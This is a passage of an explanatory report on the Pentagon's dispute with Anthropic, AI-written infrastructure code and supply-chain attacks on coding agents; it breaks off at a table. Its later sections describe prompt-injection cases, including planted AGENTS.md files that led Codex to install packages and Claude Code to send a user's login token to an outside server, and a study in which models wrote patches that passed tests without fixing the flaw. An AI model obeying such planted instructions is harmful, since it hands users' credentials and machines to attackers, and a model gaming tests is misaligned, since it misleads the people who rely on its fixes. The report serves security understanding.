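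By this definition, every AI developer manipulates its models, since training is how a developer controls what a model does. The statute is narrower only because the manipulation must also threaten to deny, disrupt or otherwise affect the product's function. Even so, it could cover much ordinary business. National Law Review gives the examples of a software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying and a developer that can send out updates.

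Henderson argued in her dissent that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it. Sabotage and malicious functions are hostile or deceptive, so the phrase should cover only manipulation of that kind. If it covered any control over a product, the earlier terms would add almost nothing, because nearly all sabotage is also a form of control. She warned that a contractor with lawful restrictions would have to drop them or risk being labeled a national security threat. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

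The majority's strongest textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, when the older statute already said "adversary". A court must give that change some effect, but it could do so by accepting that a domestic company can be a saboteur, without also treating an open refusal as legally equivalent to sabotage. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

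### The military's need for a model that works

A commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work. Michael said in a declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be useless against an incoming missile, which may leave only minutes to respond. A company could also misjudge an operation because it lacks the commander's access to intelligence.

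Training makes this problem harder because a developer cannot train a model to refuse exactly one kind of request. As Lin noted, language models can behave in ways their trainers did not intend. A model trained to avoid autonomous killing might therefore also refuse a lawful request that merely resembles it. The CDC's researchers encountered a harmless version of this problem. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during a war could lead to deaths.

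The case also raises the question of who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Congress can change the law if it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the appeals court's majority wrote that the president and the secretary must determine how to balance the risks.

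This is a strong argument for refusing to buy Claude, but a weaker one for considering Anthropic uniquely dangerous, because other suppliers also train their models to refuse some requests. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" does not remove those refusals, so the Pentagon would still have to test each replacement and give staff a way to continue without it. In Maven, at least, the documented uses of Claude were answering questions and ranking or summarising information, so a refusal would have slowed staff down but would not necessarily have stopped a weapon from firing.

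The two sides also disagree about what the terms prohibited. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic would not allow battlefield management or weapons development. RedState, a conservative site whose account of the ruling otherwise favours the government, reports that the company did allow weapons development. Michael may have been referring to restrictions that Anthropic gave up during the talks.

### Open limits and punishment for speech

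An openly stated limit and a secret change create different problems for the people using the model. If Claude refuses to write a target list, the officer knows at once and can use another method. If a supplier has secretly trained a model to omit certain targets, the officer gets a normal-looking list and has no reason to doubt it. In security terms, the refusal is a failure of availability and the secret omission is a failure of integrity. In his memo, Michael warned of hidden biases and backdoors, but most of the evidence concerned contract terms and refusals that everyone knew about.

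Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but Lin objected to the further measures it took. Hegseth had ordered contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military, and the government later conceded that no statute allowed this. Anthropic feared that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

Michael's memo is the strongest evidence that the company's public statements played a part. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asserted it should have "an approval role in the operational decision chain", behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and questioned the use of its technology in warfighting systems during active operations. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. She noted that nobody at the Pentagon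 had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and the ban. It reasoned that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation and that the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks failed. That reasoning is fair for Anthropic's general views on AI, but it does not explain why an official assessing a technical risk counted hostile press coverage as part of that risk.

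The ruling could also affect how much suppliers disclose. A company that publishes its model's limits lets the military test for them or buy something else. If publishing them can lead to a ban, some companies will drop the limits, which is what the Pentagon wants. Others may keep the limits but disclose less about them, leaving the military knowing less about the models it depends on. In a brief supporting Anthropic in California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

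### European armies and Palantir's "kill switch"

European governments have a similar worry about Maven, except that their supplier is foreign. NATO announced in June 2026 that its version of Maven was fully ready for operations, but Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish summary of a Reuters report, says tensions between President Trump and European leaders have added to concern about relying on an American company. In April, the head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out buying Maven. He told the newspaper Handelsblatt that it was unthinkable for a private company's staff to have access to a national military database.

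Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, answered these concerns in October. He told Reuters that customers have full operational control of the software and that it has no kill switch, so neither Palantir nor the US government can turn it off remotely. The customer decides whether Palantir's employees help run the system. Those who do must have the necessary security clearance and be citizens of the country concerned. Maven can also operate without them.

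The concern grew after problems with Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. Ukraine reported that terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use interceptor drones against Russian attacks. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because the restrictions came after Trump demanded that Ukraine stop striking Russian refineries. US and Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave conflicting explanations.

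Starshield is an imperfect comparison to Maven because a satellite terminal constantly needs the company's satellites, so the operator can restrict the service at any time. Maven on a customer's own servers could keep running even if Palantir stopped supporting it. Mosley's claim is therefore plausible, at least for customers who host the system themselves, but it is a company's assurance about its own product. Anthropic backed its similar claim about Claude with sworn evidence, and an opponent with every reason to challenge that claim stopped contesting it.

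A supplier can also control a customer without a kill switch. Palantir could withhold security fixes or new features, or Washington could order it to, and the system would gradually become less useful and less safe. An update could also change how the software ranks targets, which records it displays, or other functions. Unlike Claude's weights, ordinary software can be changed in small pieces, and an army that receives frequent updates may not have time to examine each one. The German commander's objection to outside staff does not address this risk, because the supplier can alter an update before it leaves its offices. To guard against this, a customer would need the right to inspect the code, enough engineers to do it, and the ability to keep running the previous version when an update looks wrong.

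## AI that writes and repairs infrastructure software

Armies that want to inspect their suppliers' updates need engineers who can read code closely, as do operators of waterworks and government websites. AI increases the amount of code these engineers have to read, but it also finds flaws that people have overlooked for decades.

### A pump that must stop at four metres

An industrial controller reads its sensors, runs its program and switches its pumps and valves, usually many times a second. Engineers write the program in software from the controller's maker. Siemens added a language model to its version, TIA Portal, in 2024, and said at the launch that the portal could take suggested code directly from the AI, without copying and pasting. According to Siemens' *Engineering Copilot TIA*, an engineer using the current tool describes in ordinary language what a machine should do and gets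 back what the company calls "production-ready code". Siemens says the tool can also write test logic and fix errors that prevent a program from being compiled, that is, translated into a form the controller can run.

*Siemens Expands Generative AI-Powered Industrial Copilot* reports that engineers at the German industrial group thyssenkrupp use the copilot to write controller code faster and to automate repetitive work such as configuring sensors. This example comes from manufacturing, so it doesn't show that any water or power company runs AI-written code.

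Suppose an engineer at a waterworks asks for a program that starts a pump when the water in a tank falls below two metres and stops it at four. The tank is five metres deep. A correct answer in the controller's language would look roughly like this:

```
IF level < 2.0 THEN
    pump := TRUE;
ELSIF level >= 4.0 THEN
    pump := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

Between two and four metres, neither condition holds, so the pump stays on or off as it was. Suppose the model writes `level = 4.0` in the third line. The code compiles and closely matches the wording of the request, "stop it at four metres", but the pump now stops only if the controller reads a level of exactly 4.0.

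If a controller is programmed to stop a pump only when the level reading is exactly four metres, it may never get that reading. If it divides a five-metre range into 27,648 steps, four metres falls at step 22,118.4, which doesn't exist. The reading goes from 3.9999 metres at one step to 4.0001 at the next, and the pump keeps running until the tank overflows.

Several ordinary engineering checks could catch this mistake, though plants vary in which ones they carry out. Compiling the program would not reveal it. A simulation might, depending on how it is run. A tester who enters 4.0 will see the pump stop and pass the program, whereas one who simulates the tank filling step by step will see it overflow. If the same model writes both the program and the test, it may well choose 4.0 for the test, because it took the request literally both times. Filling the real tank under supervision would expose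 the mistake. A float switch that cuts the pump's power at a high level, independently of the controller, would also expose it and would prevent the flood.

The float switch is the most reliable of these safeguards because it doesn't depend on anyone having read the code properly. People who can review the code may be scarce. *Engineering Copilot TIA*, a Siemens presentation (Isoketo, 2026), lists the shortage of skilled automation engineers among the problems the tool helps to solve. A plant that can't find people to write controller code will also struggle to find people who would notice an error as small as a missing "greater than" sign.

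### AI-written fixes for shared code

Much infrastructure software contains open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. One example is open62541, a library that industrial equipment uses to exchange data. Anthropic (2026), a public record of flaws that the company's models have found, lists a high-severity flaw in open62541 that could let a program write to the wrong part of memory. Every product that includes the affected code may need the fix.

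DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested whether AI could produce such fixes without human help. Seven teams built systems that searched real open-source projects for flaws, most of which the organisers had planted, and the teams could not touch their systems once the contest began. Each system had to find an input that triggered a flaw, then write a patch that stopped that input from triggering it. A bad patch can pass that test by blocking the one input without fixing the underlying mistake, so the organisers also checked the submitted patches by hand, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

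The systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA says the teams found 86% of the flaws and patched 68% of those they identified. The second figure seems to be a mistake, because 43 is 68% of the 63 challenges but 80% of the 54 flaws found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* uses a total of 70 known flaws, which lowers the results to 77% found and 61% fixed. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

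The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced 11 patches for these, all in Java projects. They patched none of the six flaws in C code, which matters because operating systems and much embedded equipment run on C.

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the contest, all seven systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. After the researchers moved the winning system to their own framework, it found 10 new bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects.

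Google's CodeMender is a commercial agent for the same job. It scans a project, confirms a suspected flaw by building an attack and running it in an isolated environment, then writes a patch. A second model judges whether the patch breaks anything else. No change reaches a project without manual approval, according to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026). In the research phase, Google DeepMind's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to the project (Google DeepMind, 2025). Projects accepted 72 of the fixes, according to Poireault's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (2026). In November the tool was still in preview.

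### Glasswing and the queue for human attention

Anthropic's Project Glasswing works on a much larger scale. Since April 2026 it has given selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws, and Anthropic has also scanned open-source projects itself. Its record for 2 November shows how the numbers shrink at each stage:

| Stage | Findings |
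|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the projects | 629 |

The firms reviewed only 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to the volunteers and staff who maintain the projects, without the firms' review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

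VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), far fewer than Anthropic's 629. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) traced the difference to VulnCheck counting only entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic counts every fix a project has released, whether or not anyone replied to the report. Anthropic's number is probably closer to the truth, but even by that count, the projects had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

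Maintainers made these 629 fixes, so they are not comparable with CodeMender's 72. The model found the flaws and sometimes proposed repairs. AI writes more of the fixes inside companies. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The company attributes that speed largely to customers repairing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers.

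Maintainers disagree about how useful AI security reports are. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains widely used encryption software, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better (*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). Penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, checked 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's free scanner. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known, and one wrong.

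Yet the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on an enormous number of devices, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from that scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Anthropic counts a bug as valid if outside testers confirm it, even if the project considers it harmless in practice. Severity ratings also differ. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

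Even accurate reports take time to read. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw that is known but unfixed is arguably more dangerous than an unknown one, since other people also have access to capable models.

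### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. On 21 October, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in.

The cause was an old design decision. When a request uses too much memory, PHP abandons it and goes straight to clean-up. If that happens while PHP is still preparing the request, the clean-up treats incomplete data as finished. In the second flaw, data left over from one visitor's request remains during the next. An attacker who controls that data can, with considerable effort, take over the program.

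People had known about parts of this problem for years. The research that uncovered the flaws built on a similar bug from 2004, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which pays for work on the language, found one of the two flaws in 2024 but stalled over a fix. The team didn't at first think the problem was urgent and worried about breaking other people's extensions, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. A professional audit in 2024 lasted two months and, for lack of money, focused on the most critical parts of the code, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

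In August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to turn the PHP weakness into a working attack during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* quotes a co-founder of Wiz, Google's cloud-security company, as calling it the most severe flaw AI had ever found. A person still chose where to look. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that OpenAI and Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools.

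AI review exposed a danger that experts had seen but dismissed as too hard to exploit. It also removed the difficulty that had kept websites safe. If criminals had done the same work first, no fix would have been ready, and the three independent discoveries suggest that someone else would soon have found it.

The developers had planned a coordinated release, but the news leaked on 20 October. Screenshots spread across social media and a security firm publicly confirmed the flaws. PHP then brought the release forward by a day (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions afterwards.

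Governments switched off their own sites as a precaution. Britain took 32 services offline, the Dutch parliament's site went down, and Finland's state IT centre shut down several services. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

About three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Attackers needed to know the exact version and build of PHP on a server, and live systems were harder to attack than demonstration systems. The worst predictions had not come true, and the precautions may be part of the reason, though more break-ins may still come to light.

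Every server had to be patched separately. By Protos' figures, more than a third of PHP websites ran versions too old for the first official fixes, although the developers soon published minimal fixes for some of those versions. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how one hosting company protected more than six million websites on 5,000 servers. The company offered 15 versions of PHP, eight of which had no official fix, so its engineers wrote their own fixes and reviewed them twice, which a small organisation with a forgotten website has no team to do.

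PHP still contained similar mistakes after the two flaws were fixed. Two days after the release, Cloudflare reported a related flaw that affected even fully updated versions. Then a PHP developer wrote an automatic check for the pattern the first two shared, in which something PHP keeps after finishing a request still refers to memory the request was using. *The wrong crash* (Bergmann, 2026) describes how this check exposed another flaw, in PHP's time zone code. Its severity was 9.2 out of 10, the same as the original pair, and PHP fixed it on 19 November.

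An automatic rule of this kind may be more useful than another round of reports. It can run on every future change to the code, whether a person or an AI writes it, and maintainers don't have to decide each time whether an AI's claims are exaggerated.

### Translating old government code

Government websites, like others, depend on PHP, and many government systems also run on code so old that few people can maintain it. AI could translate it. Anthropic lists rebuilding old code in memory-safe languages among the possible uses of models like Mythos Preview. These languages prevent a program from accessing memory it shouldn't, which would rule out most PHP2Shell-type flaws. Anthropic's claim is about what the models can do, and a government system rebuilt this way would be better evidence.

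The hard part of translating old code is preserving behaviour that nobody wrote down. Suppose a pensions program is written in COBOL, a business language from 1959. Unless the programmer specifies rounding, COBOL cuts off the digits that don't fit, so a payment of $210.679 becomes $210.67. A model that translates the program into a modern language might round it to $210.68, which looks like good practice. If this added a cent to half of ten million payments, the agency would pay out an extra $50,000, and some totals would no longer match its other records.

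An agency can test a rewritten program by running it alongside the old one on past cases and comparing every result. Replaying a million old payments would expose a rounding error almost immediately, but it would miss a mistake in a rule that none of those payments used, such as a provision for a rare kind of survivor's pension. Military software has more of these rarely used branches because some functions exist only for a war that hasn't happened, and there may be no past cases to replay.

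It is much less clear how much of the code in defence systems AI has written. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023, and that the work spans intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations and planning. They also cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Neither figure separates writing code from other uses. The Army memo on NGC2 reported hundreds of flaws in the network's applications, but such counts don't show whether a person or a model introduced them.

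As with utilities, AI-written code can also come from suppliers, who have no reason to label it. In July the US government began organising repairs by launching Gold Eagle, a programme that should lead to a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The Pentagon is one of the agencies involved.

### How often AI-written fixes fail, and who reads them

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a recent study from the password-manager company 1Password, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated security flaws in real software. Sometimes a model had one attempt, sometimes it could revise its patch with help from a checking tool, and sometimes it worked freely. The researchers also varied how accurate and complete the instructions were.

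The researchers counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and changed nothing else by mistake. Both models had a low success rate, often blocking only some of the ways to exploit a flaw or adding a guard that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Some patches subtly changed what the program did. The researchers had expected the models to fail or add a new flaw more than 30% of the time, and the results were worse. They concluded that highly automated repair currently seems more likely to alter a program's behaviour, add a flaw or hide one than to fix the problem.

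The failure rate was lower in DARPA's contest, where the systems did not fix 11 of the 54 planted flaws they found, or about 20%. That figure combines the results of seven teams, so any single system would have done worse. Together, the two sources suggest that AI-written security fixes fail between 20% and more than 50% of the time, depending on how hard the flaw is and how strictly people judge the repair.

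This range shouldn't be applied to routine new code. Both tests began with broken code, and 1Password's researchers chose difficult cases. Newer models have since appeared. To measure a rate for ordinary code, experts would need to examine a random sample of what companies release, and examine human-written code in the same way. The PHP flaws show that the human rate is not zero. It is also hard to know when the examination is finished, because experts can study a program for years without finding every flaw.

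Without a known normal rate, a few deliberately planted flaws in a batch of code would not stand out.

How closely people read AI-written code before release is even less certain. Google says its engineers approve the AI-written code that goes into its products, and CodeMender requires approval too, but approval can mean anything from an afternoon of study to a glance at a list of passed tests. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, checking 3,000 lines would take ten hours, and a coding agent can write that much in far less time.

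Companies are therefore using AI to review code as well. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) describes a tool that Google built to help the maintainers of Linux, which runs on most servers, catch bugs. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired after 3,000 lines and would probably flag `level = 4.0` at once. It is less useful if it tends to miss the same bugs as the AI that wrote the code, as might happen when both are copies of the same model. Someone also still has to decide which of its objections to act on.

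## Attacks that turned coding agents against their users

AI systems that write and review code also read a lot of text by strangers, including bug reports, documentation and comments in other people's programs. Between July 2025 and June 2026, attackers used coding agents, or tried to use them, in four well-documented campaigns. In some cases they deceived the agent, but in others the agent only launched ordinary malicious software, so a model that was harder to deceive would have made no difference. None of the campaigns required a model altered in training.

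### Why coding agents are exposed

A coding agent reads text written by strangers, acts with its user's permissions, and can install or publish software, so one sentence in a bug report can change which commands it runs. Older tools usually kept these abilities apart. A web browser displays a stranger's page but doesn't follow instructions in the text to run commands on the computer, and a script that publishes software follows the same steps whatever the latest bug report contains.

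Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) calls detecting every way an agent might mistake data for instructions "nearly an infinite problem". Some open-source developers who object to coding agents have deliberately planted text that agents might mistake for instructions. For example, the output of jqwik, a testing library, contained an instruction, hidden from human readers, to delete all jqwik tests. Hackaday could not tell whether any agent had followed it.

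Many projects also contain a file of instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md, which explains things such as how to run the tests. Agents are built to follow these instructions, so anyone who can place such a file in the right folder can direct the agent. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described one it had found in a customer's Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without asking. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the file looked like routine engineering guidelines but contained instructions for OpenAI's agent, Codex, to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation, and nobody knows how the file got there.

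Forever then tested the file, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious one, and Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, asking for a small settings change that would send the user's login token, a digital key, to the researchers' server. Claude Code complied about half the time. Half of Forever's customers at least occasionally start an agent in their Downloads folder, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*.

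### Agents that strangers deceived

Cline makes a popular coding agent. In December 2025 its developers set up a separate Claude-based assistant to sort bug reports on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, any GitHub user could file a report, and Claude could run commands while analysing it. A report's title could therefore contain a prompt injection.

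The sorting job had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the nightly job that published new versions. An attacker who got Claude to run a command could leave altered files in that storage, wait for the nightly job to load them, and then get access to the tokens Cline used to publish its software.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report, and Khan published his findings on 9 February. Cline's team removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the public library from which programmers download JavaScript packages. The management page showed no active tokens, so the team believed it had finished.

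Eight days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Its only difference from the real tool was an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Fewer machines may have been affected, since one machine can download a package several times. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

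The harm was small only because the intruder chose to add something harmless. The intruder could have used the same token to deliver a program that copied every user's passwords.

Exactly how the intruder got the token is less certain. Rizwan describes how an attacker could trick Claude and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs, but does not publish the message the intruder used. Cline's explanation that prompt injection caused the leak is therefore convincing but unconfirmed. Prompt injection did not put OpenClaw on the machines of users who downloaded the 4,000 copies, because it arrived during installation, before the users' own agents had read anything.

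*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a North Korean campaign that advertised bait packages on npm. The packages had useful functions for cryptocurrency software and persuasive documentation. They contained no malicious code, but installing one automatically installed a second package that did. When npm removed one of these second packages on 7 October 2025, the bait stayed online and kept its reputation, and the attackers released identical malicious code under another name the same day.

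On 28 February 2026, a change to a cryptocurrency trading program called openpaw-graveyard added one of the bait packages. The project's history lists Claude Opus as co-author of the change. The hidden package searched for files containing passwords and wallet keys and sent them to the attackers. Later versions also copied whole projects and gave the attackers remote access to the machine.

Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, had been detecting malicious versions of that hidden package since October, more than four months before the change, so a check against its records would have exposed the problem. The company published its report on 29 April, two months after the change. By then it had counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months, and the campaign was still running. It attributes the packages to Famous Chollima, a North Korean state-sponsored group,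 based on the campaign's targets, servers and persistence.

There is little evidence for Pezo's argument that the packages fooled coding agents more successfully than people. The evidence consists of the trading program and a post in which a bot described using one of the bait packages. CSO Online's *Supply-chain attacks take aim at your AI coding agents* (2026) points out that the attackers may have controlled that bot. A co-author credit also doesn't show who chose the package, since a person could have asked for it by name.

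Pezo's better argument is that attackers can test an attack on a public model before using it. They can ask the model a hundred times which package it would use and rewrite their package's documentation until the model picks it, which they could not do with a human programmer.

### Agents as weapons and carriers

An attacker tried to turn Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant extension for the widely used editor Visual Studio Code, against its users. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a token in the extension's build system had broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public source code repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

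The added code was designed to call the Q agent's command-line tool, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. The attacker didn't need to write a program to do this, because the agent was already installed and held the user's permissions.

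The call failed because of a syntax error by the attacker, not because a safeguard blocked it. The agent therefore never received the instruction, and nobody knows whether it would have carried it out. AWS found no changes to any customer's systems.

According to BeyondMachines, the case gained prominence because the attacker contacted 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". AWS first wrote, on 23 July 2025, that researchers had reported an attempted change and that it had not affected any end users. Two days later, AWS updated the notice to say that the code had been distributed with the extension and was still present in existing installations. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. Its notice does not include the number of installations or how long 1.84.0 was available.

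The Miasma worm, a program that used each victim to reach the next, spread in June 2026. Microsoft (2026) identified the first wave in 32 npm packages belonging to Red Hat, a company whose software runs many corporate and government servers. Installing an infected package launched a program that collected passwords and cloud keys. If the victim published packages, the worm used the stolen keys to release infected versions of those too. *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a second wave on 3 June produced at least 286 malicious versions of 57 packages in under two hours.

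These waves spread through npm and did not depend on coding agents. But the attackers also added files directly to projects on GitHub, and the worm could run when someone opened one of these projects, though not when they only downloaded it. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* shows that the agent's role varied by tool. In Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, start-up settings ran the worm automatically, without any decision by the model. A similar setting in Visual Studio Code ran it without any agent. For the editor Cursor, the attackers wrote a project rule telling the agent that the program was a necessary part of the setup. This was a prompt injection, which would have worked only if the agent acted on it.

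SafeDep found 123 repositories with these settings, and there were probably more, because GitHub's search doesn't cover everything. SafeDep does not report how many people opened them or which tool launched the worm, so the number of agents that followed the Cursor rule is unknown.

One of the repositories was Microsoft's. On 19 May an attacker had uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package to Python's public package library. Microsoft confirmed their removal an hour and 45 minutes after the first upload. On 5 June the same contributor's account appeared again, on a change that added the worm to the project's source code. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, suggests that Microsoft may not have replaced all the stolen credentials, that the worm may have infected the contributor a second time, or that someone forged the name. TechRadar's *Microsoft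 disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) favours the first explanation, which would mean Microsoft made much the same mistake as Cline.

Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that the extent of the breach was unclear, so the number of disabled repositories does not show how many were infected. The shutdown also disrupted deployments to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, because one repository held the tool that many customers used to deploy software there. More than 20 developers reported failed deployments.

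Microsoft later restored the repositories and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded their contents, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*. But on 9 June someone published what they claimed was the worm's full toolkit. Dataminr (2026) found that it targeted 15 coding agents.

### Packages that nobody had claimed

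An agent can also install dangerous software when nobody has tried to deceive it. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which explains their website or product to AI systems and often includes installation commands. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a study of 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of these domains, or about 2%, the files pointed to packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. Anyone could register one of these names and use it to distribute any code they chose.

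The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and start-ups. Records showed that agents including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes had started some of the installations.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the researchers' company as Pandex, gives slightly different counts, and puts the first contact at four minutes. It also reports tests in which two GPT-5 models ran the planted code at least 90% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort. The request asked the agent to build a project using the vendor's documentation, without mentioning the llms.txt file or any package.

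Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) describes a case in which a real attacker acted first. An instruction on the site of Clerk, a company that provides login systems, named a package that did not exist on npm, and the attacker registered the name and uploaded malicious software. Clerk corrected the file and said that users who already had the right component installed were safe, though others could have received the malicious package. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* says it is not known whether anyone did.

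This differs from prompt injection because the vendor wrote the instruction in good faith and the agent followed it correctly. The problem arose because neither checked who owned the name. A more suspicious model might not help much, because the text may contain nothing suspicious.

Sometimes a language model invents the bad package name. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security registered one such name. CSO Online reports that it had already spread to 237 GitHub repositories through shared instructions for agents, and that downloads began immediately.

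Agents also install or suggest abandoned software packages. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) covers research by Glow Labs on MCP servers, add-on programs that connect an agent to other software. In 98% of the sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server, the server's name appeared to come from the model's training data. One of these servers, which lets an agent control a web browser, has a flaw that its maintainers will not fix. A prompt injection could use the flaw to run any command on the machine. Nobody has yet seen such an attack.

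Schneier expects someone to exploit agents' trust in vendor documentation. He compares the danger to SolarWinds, the 2020 case in which intruders hid a backdoor in updates to network software used by US government agencies. In both cases the victim trusts the supplier. The SolarWinds attackers had to break into the supplier first, whereas an attacker here needs only to register an unused name, but would reach only those who follow that particular instruction in the documentation.

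### How far from a power station or a ministry

None of these attacks is publicly known to have reached critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, water system or transport network. The few dozen contacts in the llms.txt study came from real but unnamed companies, and the researchers' code was harmless. PromptMink's known victim was a trading program written for a programming contest.

The Red Hat case is the most useful to follow further because Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) records where the attack stopped. The infected packages belong to the web interface of Red Hat's Hybrid Cloud Console. The first five rows below describe what happened, and the other five describe a hypothetical scenario in which a contractor uses one of the packages to build a customer website for a water utility.

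| Barrier | What the attack had to get past | Result |
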